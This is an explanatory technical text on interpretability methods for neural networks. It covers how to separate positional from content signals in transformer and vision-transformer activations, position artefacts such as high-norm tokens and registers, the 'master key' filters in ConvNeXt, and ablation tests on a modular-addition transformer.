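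Someone who saw only the network with σ = 2 might conclude that the task doesn't lead transformers to learn a grid. If the initialization is unknown, the lack of a visible pattern in a learned encoding is therefore weak evidence that the network learned no structure. If the initial values are available, it helps to plot the change during training, because large random starting values can hide smaller learned changes.

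### Splitting activations into position and content

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, give a simple way to separate the two sources. Run the network on many texts of equal length, and let h(c, t) be the activation vector for text c at position t. Then write

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

Here μ is the mean over all texts and positions. The position mean pos(t) is the average over texts at position t, minus μ. The context mean ctx(c) is the average over positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is whatever remains.

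For example, one coordinate might have these values in three texts of four tokens:

| | position 1 | position 2 | position 3 | position 4 | ctx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text A | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 | −2 |
| text B | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| text C | 9 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 2 |
| pos | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | μ = 10 |

The third value in text A splits into 10 + 1 − 2 − 1, so its residual is −1. Adding up the squares of each part over all twelve cells gives 60 for position, 32 for context and 6 for the residual. Position therefore accounts for 60/98, or 61%, of the variation. With so few texts, some of this could be due to chance, because independent random numbers in a table this size would give position 3/11, or 27%, on average. With thousands of texts, the share due to chance is close to zero.

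Song and Zhong used 6,400 samples and left out the first token. They compared the strength of the strongest direction in the position means with that of the strongest direction in all the centred activations. The ratio was 0.84 for GPT-2 on web text but 0.14 for Llama 2. The position means formed smooth curves, often spirals, in layer after layer. A principal component plot of raw GPT-2 activations would mostly show these curves, so it is better to subtract the position means before looking for content.

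Position may still matter a lot in Llama 2 despite the low figure, because the model uses RoPE, which acts inside the attention scores and adds nothing directly to the activations. The scores therefore need to be separated too. In a model like GPT-2, one can write each activation as a position part plus everything else, the content, and multiply out query times key. This gives four terms: position with position, position with content, content with position, and content with content. Song and Zhong plotted these terms separately for heads that help GPT-2 continue repeated sequences. The position-position term explained attention to neighbouring tokens, while the content-content term explained attention to identical tokens.

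With RoPE, even the content-content term contains waves, because the rotation comes between the query and the key. Here one can average the scores over all token pairs at each distance, across many texts, and subtract that average. Ruscio and colleagues use such a baseline, with one free value for each distance.

The split has three blind spots:

- Content that always occurs in the same place counts as position. If every text begins with a title, the position means at the start describe titles. Starting the texts at random points in longer documents fixes this.
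- A pattern tied to a moving landmark, such as a wave that starts at each full stop, mostly cancels in the position means and ends up in the residual.
- The residual also holds information about individual tokens and effects that combine position with content, like the apostrophe head. It isn't just noise.

### Shuffled, shifted and constant text

A more direct test is to change the text, most simply by shuffling its tokens while keeping any BOS token in front. A pattern that survives doesn't depend on word order. Song and Zhong gave the language model BLOOM random tokens, and its position means kept their smooth shape. However, shuffling keeps the vocabulary, so a head that attends to every comma will still do so. Averaging over many shuffles removes such patterns. A pattern may also disappear because the network wasn't trained on such garbled text, rather than because the pattern represented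 meaning.

Putting neutral words in front of a text shifts it to later positions. A pattern that follows content should move with the text, while one that follows absolute position should stay where it was. If the pattern repeats every 8 tokens, the shift should be 4 tokens, because the two outcomes look alike after a shift of 8 or 16. The added words also change the context, so it helps to try several different ones.

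In GPT-2, one can move a text to later positions without adding words before it by giving the same tokens later position vectors. This doesn't work with RoPE, because adding 100 to every position number leaves the distances between tokens, and therefore the attention scores, unchanged. Shifting all the tokens together also can't show whether a diagonal stripe comes from distance or from content, because the words stay the same distance apart.

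The third test fills the whole input with one token. Content is the same everywhere, so any differences across the input must come from position. In a model with RoPE, the attention scores depend only on distance, and the heatmap shows the head's waves as diagonal stripes. The strength of each wave depends on the chosen token, so the test needs repeating with many tokens.

Constant text can also put the network into an unusual state, so a map made from it may not show how the network handles ordinary text. When Kiya and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B a single repeated token without a BOS token, the huge activations that normally occur at the start of a text appeared at every position.

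### Position information from the causal mask

More seriously, constant text can hide a model's ability to represent position. In a model with RoPE and no BOS token, every token in such text starts with the same activations. Attention then averages identical value vectors, which gives the same vector whatever the attention weights. The activations therefore stay the same at every position in every layer, so the test detects no position information. With ordinary text, the same model can still acquire position information through the causal mask.

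If an untrained head has no positional encoding and spreads its attention equally over the positions the causal mask allows, its output at position n is the average of the first n value vectors. If those vectors are independent and equally long, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions m and n, with m the smaller, is close to √(m/n). That is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11 but 0.5 for positions 10 and 40, so a heatmap of similarities has a bright diagonal. The diagonal also widens along the text. Similarity with position 10 stays above 0.9 up to position 12, with position 100 up to 123, and with position 1,000 up to 1,234. This pattern comes from the mask and averaging, but it could easily be mistaken for sensitivity to short, medium and long stretches of text.

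Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found this kind of pattern in practice by measuring how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had activations more similar to the current token's. In untrained networks, the proportion was about 0.5 (chance) in the embeddings and at least 0.97 after one layer. Training on four tasks with digits weakened the pattern, lowering the proportion at that layer to between 0.80 and 0.95.

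A causal mask only partly replaces a position encoding. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that a causal mask alone let a model learn a preference for the beginning of a sequence but not for the end. In Ito and colleagues' grid puzzle, networks with only a causal mask reached just 56% even on the puzzles they were trained on.

The mask still matters in models with RoPE. Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position improved predictions of attention scores after accounting for distance. Averaged over the heads, it explained an extra 1 to 2% of the variance, but for the first five query positions it explained an extra 25 to 31%. Switching off the mask reduced the average improvement to between 9% and 35% of its original size. The models were trained with the mask, so removing it puts them in an unfamiliar state, and the exact percentages may not apply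 to normal operation.

The shuffle test can't isolate the mask's effect, because the mask works the same way on any text. In Llama-3.2-1B, the improvement was 0.012 on Wikipedia articles and between 0.011 and 0.013 on random tokens. It helps to leave out roughly the first 25 tokens, where Ruscio and colleagues found most of the effect, and to draw the same heatmap for an untrained copy of the model with the same mask and encoding. The untrained copy is particularly important for claims that attention heads behave like wavelets, since the mask and the rotation can each produce structure at many scales.

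## Position artefacts in image models

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a token. It has no causal mask, but most designs add a learned position embedding to every patch. When researchers colour the output tokens by their first three principal components and lay them out as an image, a grid-like pattern often covers the objects. Other maps of the same networks show a few conspicuous spots in empty parts of the background. Two teams proposed different causes and remedies for these artefacts, and later work showed to what extent they were studying the same thing.

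### Three tests of a fixed pattern

*Denoising Vision Transformers* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) traced the grid-like texture to the position embeddings. Its main evidence comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels.

They first replaced all the patch content with zeros, so that the network received only position embeddings. The output had a similar pattern, which rules out the image as its source. With no content, the patch tokens differ only in their position embeddings, and the rest of the network treats identical tokens identically, so any difference between patches in the output must start with the embeddings. But an all-zero input is unlike anything in the training data, so this test can't show that the pattern is also present in the features of ordinary photographs.

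In one video, the content of the frames changed a great deal, but the pattern stayed in roughly the same place in the frame. The pattern therefore doesn't belong to the objects, because it would have moved with them. This test needs a moving camera or very different frames, because a fixed camera also keeps the background in place, and the pattern could come from the background.

Yang and colleagues also examined a DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings, and its features lacked the pattern. Cutting the image into patches is therefore not enough to create the pattern, though something else in the training may be necessary in addition to the embeddings.

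### Separating content from position with crops

To remove the pattern, Yang and colleagues write the network's output for an image x as

ViT(x) ≈ f(x) + g(E) + h(x, E),

where E stands for the position embeddings. The term f is the content, g depends only on a patch's place in the frame, and h is a residual for effects that combine the two. Song and Zhong's split for language models has similar parts but averages over many texts. Yang and colleagues instead take many random crops of a single image, resizing and flipping them. A dog's ear then appears in many parts of the frame, and its content moves with it while the position term stays put.

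Suppose an image has four places in a row, a to d, and the network sees three at a time. One coordinate of its output might be:

| | left patch | middle patch | right patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| crop of a, b, c | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| crop of b, c, d | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Place b gives 8 in the middle but 5 on the left, and place c gives 5 in the middle but 2 on the right. The middle position therefore adds 3 more than either side. Subtracting this 3 from the middle values leaves contents of 1, 5, 2 and 4, up to a constant that could belong to either the position term or the content term.

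Real features don't split so neatly, so Yang and colleagues fit the terms by gradient descent. A small network maps coordinates in the original image to content features, and a grid of vectors, shared by all the crops, holds the position term. Training brings their sum close to the actual features. Halfway through training, they freeze the position term and add a second small network to predict the residual, with a penalty that keeps the residual small. Fitting every image this way is slow, so they then train a single transformer block on 10,000 cleaned examples to convert raw features into clean ones directly.

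The table gives scores before and after adding this block. The segmentation score measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, and the depth score is the percentage of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

| model | segmentation, VOC2012 | segmentation, ADE20k | depth, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.6 → 84.8 | 47.3 → 48.7 | 86.9 → 87.6 |
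| DINOv2 with registers | 83.6 → 84.5 | 48.2 → 49.3 | 87.9 → 88.3 |
| DINO | 63.0 → 66.2 | 31.0 → 32.4 | 73.2 → 73.5 |
| CLIP | 77.8 → 79.0 | 40.5 → 41.1 | 74.0 → 74.6 |
| EVA-02 | 71.5 → 73.2 | 37.5 → 37.9 | 63.7 → 68.5 |
| DeiT-III | 70.6 → 73.4 | 32.7 → 36.6 | 72.2 → 71.4 |

Some of the benefit comes from combining many crops, which would reduce any noise. In a separate segmentation test, the raw features scored 65.4. Fitting only the content term raised this to 67.8, adding the position term raised it to 70.8, and adding the residual raised it by 0.1. Removing position therefore accounts for a little over half of the gain.

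The method assumes that an object's features should be the same anywhere in the frame, which isn't right for every purpose. *ElasticDino* (2026) warns that removing all positional information severely reduces a model's ability to represent how objects are arranged.

### Isolated tokens with very large values

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, studied the bright spots by measuring each token's norm, the length of the vector that represents it. In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training was complete. They occurred on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background.

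Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens to find out what the outliers contain:

| task | normal patch | high-norm patch |
|---|---|---|
| name the patch's position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| identify the type of aircraft in the image | 17.1% | 79.1% |

The outliers hold less information about their own patch and much more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches as working memory. They then trained new models with extra tokens, called registers, that don't correspond to any patch and are discarded at the end. In these models, the high-norm patches disappeared. A probe on a register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% from an outlier patch in the equivalent model without registers, which supports the idea that the registers had replaced the outlier patches as working memory.

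Position still had some influence on where the outliers appeared. A map of their locations, added up over many images, had vertical stripes. During training, the original DINOv2 code shrank a 16 by 16 grid of position embeddings to 7 by 7 without smoothing it first. The same mistake creates false stripes in a shrunken heatmap. Models that Darcet and colleagues trained with smoothing had outliers but no stripes.

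### Where the two accounts conflict

Registers and denoising mostly remove different artefacts. The grid-like texture covers every patch and stays in the same place from image to image, while the high-norm tokens are few and tend to appear in the empty areas of each image. In Darcet and colleagues' test, a probe on normal patches predicted the correct position 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with them. Registers therefore barely changed the position information, which explains why denoising still improved the DINOv2 model with registers.

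Darcet and colleagues found outlier tokens only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, whereas Yang and colleagues found artefacts in small models too and concluded that size was not the explanation. Much of this disagreement arises because the teams were describing different artefacts. The patterns in the small models didn't have the extreme norms of the outlier tokens. Yang and colleagues also call position embeddings the primary source of artefacts in general, but their tests don't establish that for the high-norm tokens.

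Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the register study on more models. They found high-norm tokens in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, so size isn't a reliable guide to whether a model outside the DINOv2 family has them. In DINOv2-L, the tokens at bright spots in the attention map did not always have high norms. They regard the origin of the outliers as an open question.

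For some measurements, Baxevanakis and colleagues define outliers as the top 2% of tokens by norm. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) similarly takes the top 2.37% in the small DINOv2 model, where both register studies found no real outliers. A percentile cutoff always selects some tokens, whether or not they form a distinct group. Plotting the norms and looking for a gap, as Darcet and colleagues did, is safer.

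Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a more specific mechanism. In an OpenCLIP model, fewer than ten neurons in one layer were consistently very active on outlier patches. By copying the high activations of a small set of such neurons to other patches and setting them to zero elsewhere, they could move the outliers anywhere, even into the shape of a heart. They could also move the outliers to an extra blank token, which gave a trained model a register without retraining. On an object-finding task, this raised DINOv2's score from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a model trained with registers. They did not examine whether position encodings help to create the outliers.

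### Newer models still encode position

DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, has four registers and uses RoPE instead of learned embeddings. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its patch norms stayed stable. However, a different problem appeared after about 200,000 training steps, when unrelated patches became increasingly similar to each other and segmentation got worse. The developers added a training term that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier checkpoint.

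The position signal also remains. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict each patch's coordinates. They used microscope images of materials with no preferred direction, because in ordinary photographs a probe could use the sky to tell top from bottom. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

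| model | encoding | trained with labels or captions | R², microscope images | R², white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | RoPE | no | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2 (small) | learned | no | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| DINO (base) | learned | no | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| CLIP | learned | yes | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| EVA-02 | RoPE | yes | 0.09 | −0.10 |

RoPE models have both the highest and the lowest scores, so the type of encoding doesn't determine the result. RoPE supplies only relative positions, but a model can infer absolute positions from the image's edges, since a patch with no others to its left must be at the left edge. Pawlowsky and colleagues confirmed that even a single attention layer with RoPE can learn to output coordinates.

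They then replaced DINOv2's position embeddings with ALiBi, which reduces attention scores in proportion to distance. Their version measures distance as if opposite edges of the image were joined, so no patch is nearer to an edge than any other. After further training to imitate the original features, R² fell from 0.86 to −0.06, while segmentation scores stayed about the same. When they used fixed sine waves instead of ALiBi, the position bias came back, so the extra training had not removed it. Yang and colleagues' denoiser reduced R² only to 0.80.

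A low R² doesn't rule out a grid-like texture, because a pattern that repeats every few patches contains little information about coordinates. This may be why Yang and colleagues saw artefacts in CLIP and EVA-02.

Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, tested what makes the pattern strong. They gave each network eight images of white noise and measured how much of the response was the same every time:

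κ = ⟨average of R₁ to R₄, average of R₅ to R₈⟩ / average of ‖Rᵢ‖²

Rᵢ is the matrix of the final layer's keys for the i-th noise image, with their mean over patches subtracted. The angle brackets denote the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two averages. κ is 1 if the response is identical for every image and about 0 if nothing recurs. Comparing separate noise images also guards against phantom oscillations, because smoothed noise produces different waves each time.

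The 24 models were all trained without labels. Those trained with only an image-level objective, which rewards matching summaries of different crops of an image, had κ between 0.08 and 0.24. The others were also trained to predict the content of individual patches, usually hidden ones, and had κ between 0.48 and 0.96. DINOv3 had the highest values. Lin and colleagues then trained two small networks that differed only in whether their training included the patch-level objective. The one trained with it had a much stronger pattern in its last layer. Continuing to train a finished model without the objective weakened the pattern.

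The original DINO has learned position embeddings and a strong positional pattern in its middle layers, but the pattern mostly fades before the output. Position encodings probably supply the signal, while the training objective affects how much of it survives. A probe can still recover position from DINO because it can detect a signal that makes up only a small share of the variance.

Lin and colleagues also ran an object-finding program on the features of 50 white-noise images. With DINOv3 it drew the same box on all 50, and with DINOv2 it drew the same box on 46. Shrinking the directions that contain the pattern raised DINOv3's score on real photographs from 42.5% to 68.1%, almost equal to DINO's 68.7%. Shrinking random directions made no difference.

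In the same task, registers raised the score of the large DINOv2 model from 46.4% to 58.9%, but added less than 3 points to the scores of the small and base models. This fits Darcet and colleagues' finding that only the larger DINOv2 models have high-norm tokens. Shrinking the position pattern raised the scores of all three models to between 63% and 66%.

### Zero padding in convolutional networks

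A convolution filter responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, except near the edges of the image. Many networks surround each layer's input with zeros so that the output stays the same size. Take a row of seven 1s and a filter that adds up three neighbours. With zero padding, the first layer gives 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. Applying the filter again gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5, and a third time gives 13, 22, 26, 27, 26, 22, 13. After three layers, only the middle value is unaffected by the edges, and a heatmap of these activations would show a smooth blob in the centre even though the input was uniform.

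In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) trained a small readout layer to predict horizontal position from the features of pretrained classifiers. On photographs, its predictions had a rank correlation with true position of 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the readout was given raw pixels instead. On white images, the two networks' correlations rose to 0.87 and 0.99. The readout had no padding, so it couldn't have created the signal itself. In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) found that zero padding leads networks to encode position, that networks without padding don't encode it, and that position information can help or harm performance depending on the task.

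### The order of tests for a new image model

It makes sense to start with tests that need no training, because they often settle the matter.

1. Plot the norms of all the tokens, layer by layer. If a few form a separate group, set them aside before computing principal components or choosing colours.
2. Run the model on an all-zero input and on at least eight white-noise images. The zero input reveals even faint position effects, because nothing else varies between patches. The noise images show how strong those effects are when the input also varies.
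3. Shift and flip real images, and check whether the pattern moves with the content or stays in the frame. The shift should not be a multiple of the pattern's period.
4. Train a probe to predict coordinates from images with no preferred direction, and repeat this on an untrained copy of the network.
5. If the pattern partly moves and partly stays, fit separate content and position terms using crops, and look for features in the content term.
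6. Retrain the model only if the claim is about the cause. Change one thing at a time: the position encoding, the patch-level objective, the registers or, in a convolutional network, the padding.

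## Testing whether the network uses the pattern

A pattern can come from training, follow the content of the input and still have no effect on the output. In Anthropic's one-layer transformer, for example, some large virtual weights did almost nothing because other parts of the model overrode them. To find out whether a pattern matters, researchers change it and measure the effect on the network's performance. They can replace the pattern with a simplified version (substitution), remove it or remove everything else (ablation), or build it into a new network before training.

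### Reducing thousands of filters to eight

A depthwise convolution gives each channel its own small filter, and a separate 1×1 convolution then mixes the channels at each position. In ConvNext, a family of image classifiers built this way, every depthwise filter is a 7×7 grid of weights, so one can draw the filters from any layer.

Researchers clustered millions of depthwise filters and found a few groups that resemble Gaussian bell curves and their derivatives. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) proposed that these filters tend towards the same general set whatever the data, task or architecture. They trained a ConvNeXt network on photographs of man-made objects, copied its filters into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as with newly learned filters. Shuffling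 the copied filters across layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%.

The next step was to find the smallest set of filters that would be enough. In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder to encode each filter as one number between 0 and 1, then decoded 50 evenly spaced numbers into 50 candidate filters. They replaced every filter in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with its closest candidate, then repeatedly dropped the candidate whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight candidates were left. A second search among variants of the ten best produced the final eight "master key filters".

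The closest candidate is the one that best matches the learned filter after rescaling and a constant shift. If x is a candidate and y is the learned filter, the replacement is ax + b, with a and b chosen to minimise the squared error. Suppose the learned filter has weights 1, 3 and 6, and the candidate is −1, 0, 1. Because the candidate's weights add up to zero, b is the average of the learned weights, 3.33. The scale a is the sum of the products divided by the sum of the candidate's squares, (−1 + 0 + 6)/2 = 2.5. The replacement is therefore 0.83, 3.33, 5.83. The candidate −1, 2, −1 would give 3.5, 3, 3.5, which is further from the learned filter.

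### Fitting formulas to the eight filters

Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, replaced the eight learned grids with formulas from scale-space theory, which studies images at different amounts of blur:

| filters | idealised operation |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | slight blur, then the difference between two adjacent pixels, vertical or horizontal |
| 5–6 | blur, then the difference between the pixels on either side of the centre |
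| 7 | sharpening |
| 8 | blur |

Each blur is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of σ pixels. One can estimate σ by treating the sizes of the weights as a distribution over positions and taking the square root of its variance. A one-dimensional blur with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 at positions −1, 0 and 1 has a variance of 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4, so σ is √0.4, or about 0.63 pixels.

Variance is a less reliable measure of width for real filters because it multiplies each weight by its squared distance from the centre, which amplifies the small irregular weights near the edge of the grid. For filter 8, the raw variance implies a σ of about 1.54, and subtracting a constant background reduces that to about 0.83. The method that worked best also counts weights near the edge less and matches the result to an ideal filter measured in the same way, which gives about 0.61. Minimising the weight-by-weight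 error gives nearly the same value for filter 8, so its small size doesn't depend on the method that worked best. The estimates for filters 1 to 6 vary more.

### What the accuracy figures show

The experiments used ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, so guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

| filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | other weights trained with these filters? | accuracy |
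|---|---|---|
| 6,624 filters, trained as usual | yes | 82.79% |
| eight learned filters, frozen | yes | 82.70% |
| eight idealised filters, frozen | yes | 82.54% |
| eight idealised filters with trainable σ | yes | 82.61% |
| eight learned filters, swapped in | no | 76.7% |
| eight idealised filters, swapped in | no | 65.70% |
| eight random filters, swapped in | no | 0.10% |

The first four figures come from Lindeberg and colleagues, who averaged three runs of each network. The ordinary network varied by about 0.09 points between runs, so the 0.1-point loss with eight learned filters could be noise. A network of this design therefore doesn't need thousands of individually learned filter shapes. Using the idealised filters lost a quarter of a point, a small but probably real difference, so filters defined by simple formulas work nearly as well.

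Neither result shows what an ordinary trained network does with its own filters, because the other weights had 300 passes through the data to adapt to the replacements. Swapping filters in a finished network is a more direct test, and in that test the formulas gave at most 65.70% accuracy. That is far above guessing, so the idealised shapes preserve much of what the network uses. But the 17-point loss means the details they leave out also affect the output. Some of the loss may come from small errors building up over 18 layers whose other weights are adapted to the original filters.

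The result for random filters is weak evidence that the eight shapes are special. A learned filter has 49 weights. If the random filters had independent weights, the best match among eight would typically reproduce about 6% of the variation in a learned filter, so the swap would have discarded nearly all of the original filters' structure. Any set of filters that matched the originals poorly enough could cause a similar drop in accuracy. When Babaiee and colleagues swapped in ten filters sampled evenly from their autoencoder, accuracy was only 1.0%, even though the autoencoder had learned from real filters.

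The frozen runs with idealised filters also relied on trained networks. Lindeberg and colleagues chose which of the eight filters to give each channel by finding the closest match in a fully trained network. They took the other starting weights from a network that had already learned to fill in hidden parts of images. The shuffling result suggests that the assignment of filters may not matter much, but it comes from another version of ConvNeXt with thousands of different filters. A run that assigned the eight filters at random would show whether the assignment matters here.

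### The baseline with random frozen filters

The claim that these eight shapes matter needs a comparison between the 82.70% and the result from a network whose filters are random and frozen, with the rest of the network trained in the same way. The main results of the two 2025 papers don't include that comparison, but earlier work on other networks shows how much difference it can make.

In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze the spatial filters of several standard classifiers at their random starting values and trained everything else. On ImageNet, most of the networks lost between 3.21 and 8.19 points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35.34.

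The difference comes from the 1×1 convolutions. Suppose one channel passes through two frozen filters, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the first output from the second is equivalent to applying the filter (−1, 0, 1), which detects edges, although neither frozen filter does so on its own. A trained 1×1 convolution can perform this subtraction, and with enough different frozen filters on the same channel it can build any filter. The networks with small losses have a 1×1 convolution after each spatial one, while ResNet-18 doesn't.

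Gavrikov and Keuper tested this explanation by adding 1×1 convolutions to a variant of ResNet-18 and increasing the number of random filters that feed them:

| filters per output channel, relative to the original | random, frozen | trained |
|---|---|---|
| original network, no added 1×1 convolutions | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| 1 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| 8 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| 64 | 72.46% | 71.94% |

With enough random 3×3 filters, the frozen network came within 0.14 points of the original. Tests on a smaller dataset showed that freezing reduces performance more when the filters are larger, because trained filters concentrate their variation near the centre while random ones spread it evenly. ConvNeXt's filters are 7×7. Each channel has only one, so the network's 1×1 convolutions can combine filters freely only if several channels carry similar content.

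A closer comparison comes from Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022), in *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*. They froze two kinds of random filters. In one, every weight was independent. In the other, neighbouring weights tended to be similar, the centre varied most, and the filters became more spread out in deeper layers. Trockman and colleagues copied these general tendencies from trained networks, but each filter was still a random draw. After 50 passes through ImageNet, the accuracies were:

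| network | trained as usual | frozen, independent weights | frozen, structured random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 75.99% | 64.17% | 75.21% |
| ConvNeXt-Atto | 69.96% | 51.43% | 64.52% |
| ConvMixer-1024/32 | 72.18% | 64.94% | 73.12% |

In ConvNeXt-Tiny, replacing unstructured noise with structured noise recovered 11 of the 12 points lost by freezing. The eight master key filters also have smooth shapes with most of their weight near the centre. Much of their success may therefore come from these general properties rather than from their particular combination of derivatives, blur and sharpening. The 75.21 and 82.70 results aren't directly comparable, because the master key experiments used a newer version of ConvNeXt and trained it for six times as long.

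The requirement may be looser still in some designs. ConvMixer also has depthwise filters, and *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that it did about as well with frozen impulse filters as with learned ones. An impulse filter has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it only shifts the channel by a few pixels. Variety seems to matter, however. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025), Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey gave every channel of a ResNet the same nine random filters, and its accuracy fell well below that of a network with different random filters for each channel. A fair comparison for the master key filters should therefore include two baselines, one that reuses a set of eight structured random filters throughout the network and one that has thousands of different ones.

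The same gap affects the results on small datasets. On photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs, a small ConvNeXt scored 36.3% with ordinary training and 66.4% with the eight frozen filters. But in the 2024 paper, the same network reached 52.4% when it reused the frozen filters from its own first round of training, so about half of the improvement was possible without the eight filters. Gavrikov and Keuper found that freezing random filters can reduce overfitting, so some of the rest could come from having fewer weights to train.

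### Most of the fitted filters have similar sizes

With the best fitting method, most values of σ for the eight filters lie between about 0.5 and 0.8 pixels. A Gaussian with σ = 0.6 puts about half of its weight on a single pixel. Filters 5 and 6 are wider, with an average σ of 0.96, compared with 0.63 for filters 1 to 4. These averages differ by a factor of only 1.5, although Lindeberg and colleagues treat the two groups as separate scale levels.

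When the researchers made σ trainable, the averages became 0.65 and 0.53, which differ by a factor of 1.2. The trainable version used a slightly different formula for the Gaussian, so the values aren't strictly comparable, but training did not appear to push the two groups apart. This is weak evidence for filters at widely separated scales.

Filter 8, the blur, is a better candidate. About 63% of the network's channels use it, and their trained values of σ average about 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The network may therefore use several distinct amounts of blur, but one continuous group could also produce a wide spread. Telling these apart would take a histogram with separate peaks, and then a test that removes one peak at a time. Fixing σ for every filter lowered the score by only 0.06 points, so a network trained without that range of blurs does nearly as well.

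The pixels here are cells of each layer's own grid. ConvNeXt first reduces each 4 by 4 block of image pixels to one cell, then halves the resolution three more times. A σ of 0.6 therefore corresponds to about 2.4 pixels of the original image in the first stage and 19 in the last. The whole network does process the image at several scales, but its designers chose them.

### Removing and keeping frequencies in modular addition

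Substitution works well when one can write down a simpler version of the pattern. In other cases, the pattern suggests an explanation of what the network computes, and one can test it by removing the parts of the network that the explanation depends on.

The best-known example concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 10 + 4 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, using 30% of all pairs for training. Many heatmaps of the network's activations, with the first number on one axis and the second on the other, showed regular waves.

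The waves suggested that the network treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 4 becomes 120°. The network would store the cosine and sine of each angle and combine them with the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

Here cos(A + B) = 0.5 × (−0.5) − (−0.87) × 0.87 = 0.5, and sin(A + B) = (−0.87) × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network would score each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum.

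With one frequency, the right answer scores 1 but its neighbours score 0.87, which is too close for a confident choice. Adding a second frequency, at which each hour counts as 150°, separates them:

| hours from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| score at 30° per hour | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| score at both frequencies | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

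Nanda and colleagues found five key frequencies, which complete 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles over the 113 numbers. A sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. They then tested whether the network depended on these frequencies. The loss measures how far the network is from giving the right answer with full confidence, so lower is better:

| change to the trained network | loss |
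|---|---|
| none | 0.00000024 |
| keep only the key frequencies in the outputs | 0.00000007 |
| keep only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry their sines and cosines | 0.00000012 |
| remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| for comparison: guess all 113 answers equally | 4.73 |

Removing the ten directions made the network worse than guessing, while keeping only them improved it. The pattern is therefore necessary and sufficient for this network's performance. Removing any one key frequency from the outputs also raised the loss substantially. Removing other frequencies did no harm, which shows that not every alteration of this size breaks the network.

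The researchers also repeated the test during training. The network memorised its training examples within about 1,400 steps but still failed on new ones. Over the next 8,000 steps, its loss on the training examples hardly changed, but the loss with the key frequencies removed rose steadily. So the network was coming to depend on the waves well before it could answer new examples well.

The network uses the five frequencies, whose wavelengths range from about 2.2 to 8.1 numbers, to separate the right answer from the wrong ones. None of them represents coarser or finer structure than the others, though the different wavelengths could suggest this. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by 14 and taking the remainder after dividing by 113 only relabels the numbers. Addition works as before, and the wave with 14 cycles becomes a wave with one.

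### How an ablation can mislead

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the removed part. Suppose a unit outputs 5 for every input. It carries no information about the input, but later layers were trained with that value at 5, so setting it to zero may badly damage the output. Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs avoids this. If the unit does vary, researchers can also copy its value from another input, which keeps the value realistic and shows whether the output changes to match that other input.

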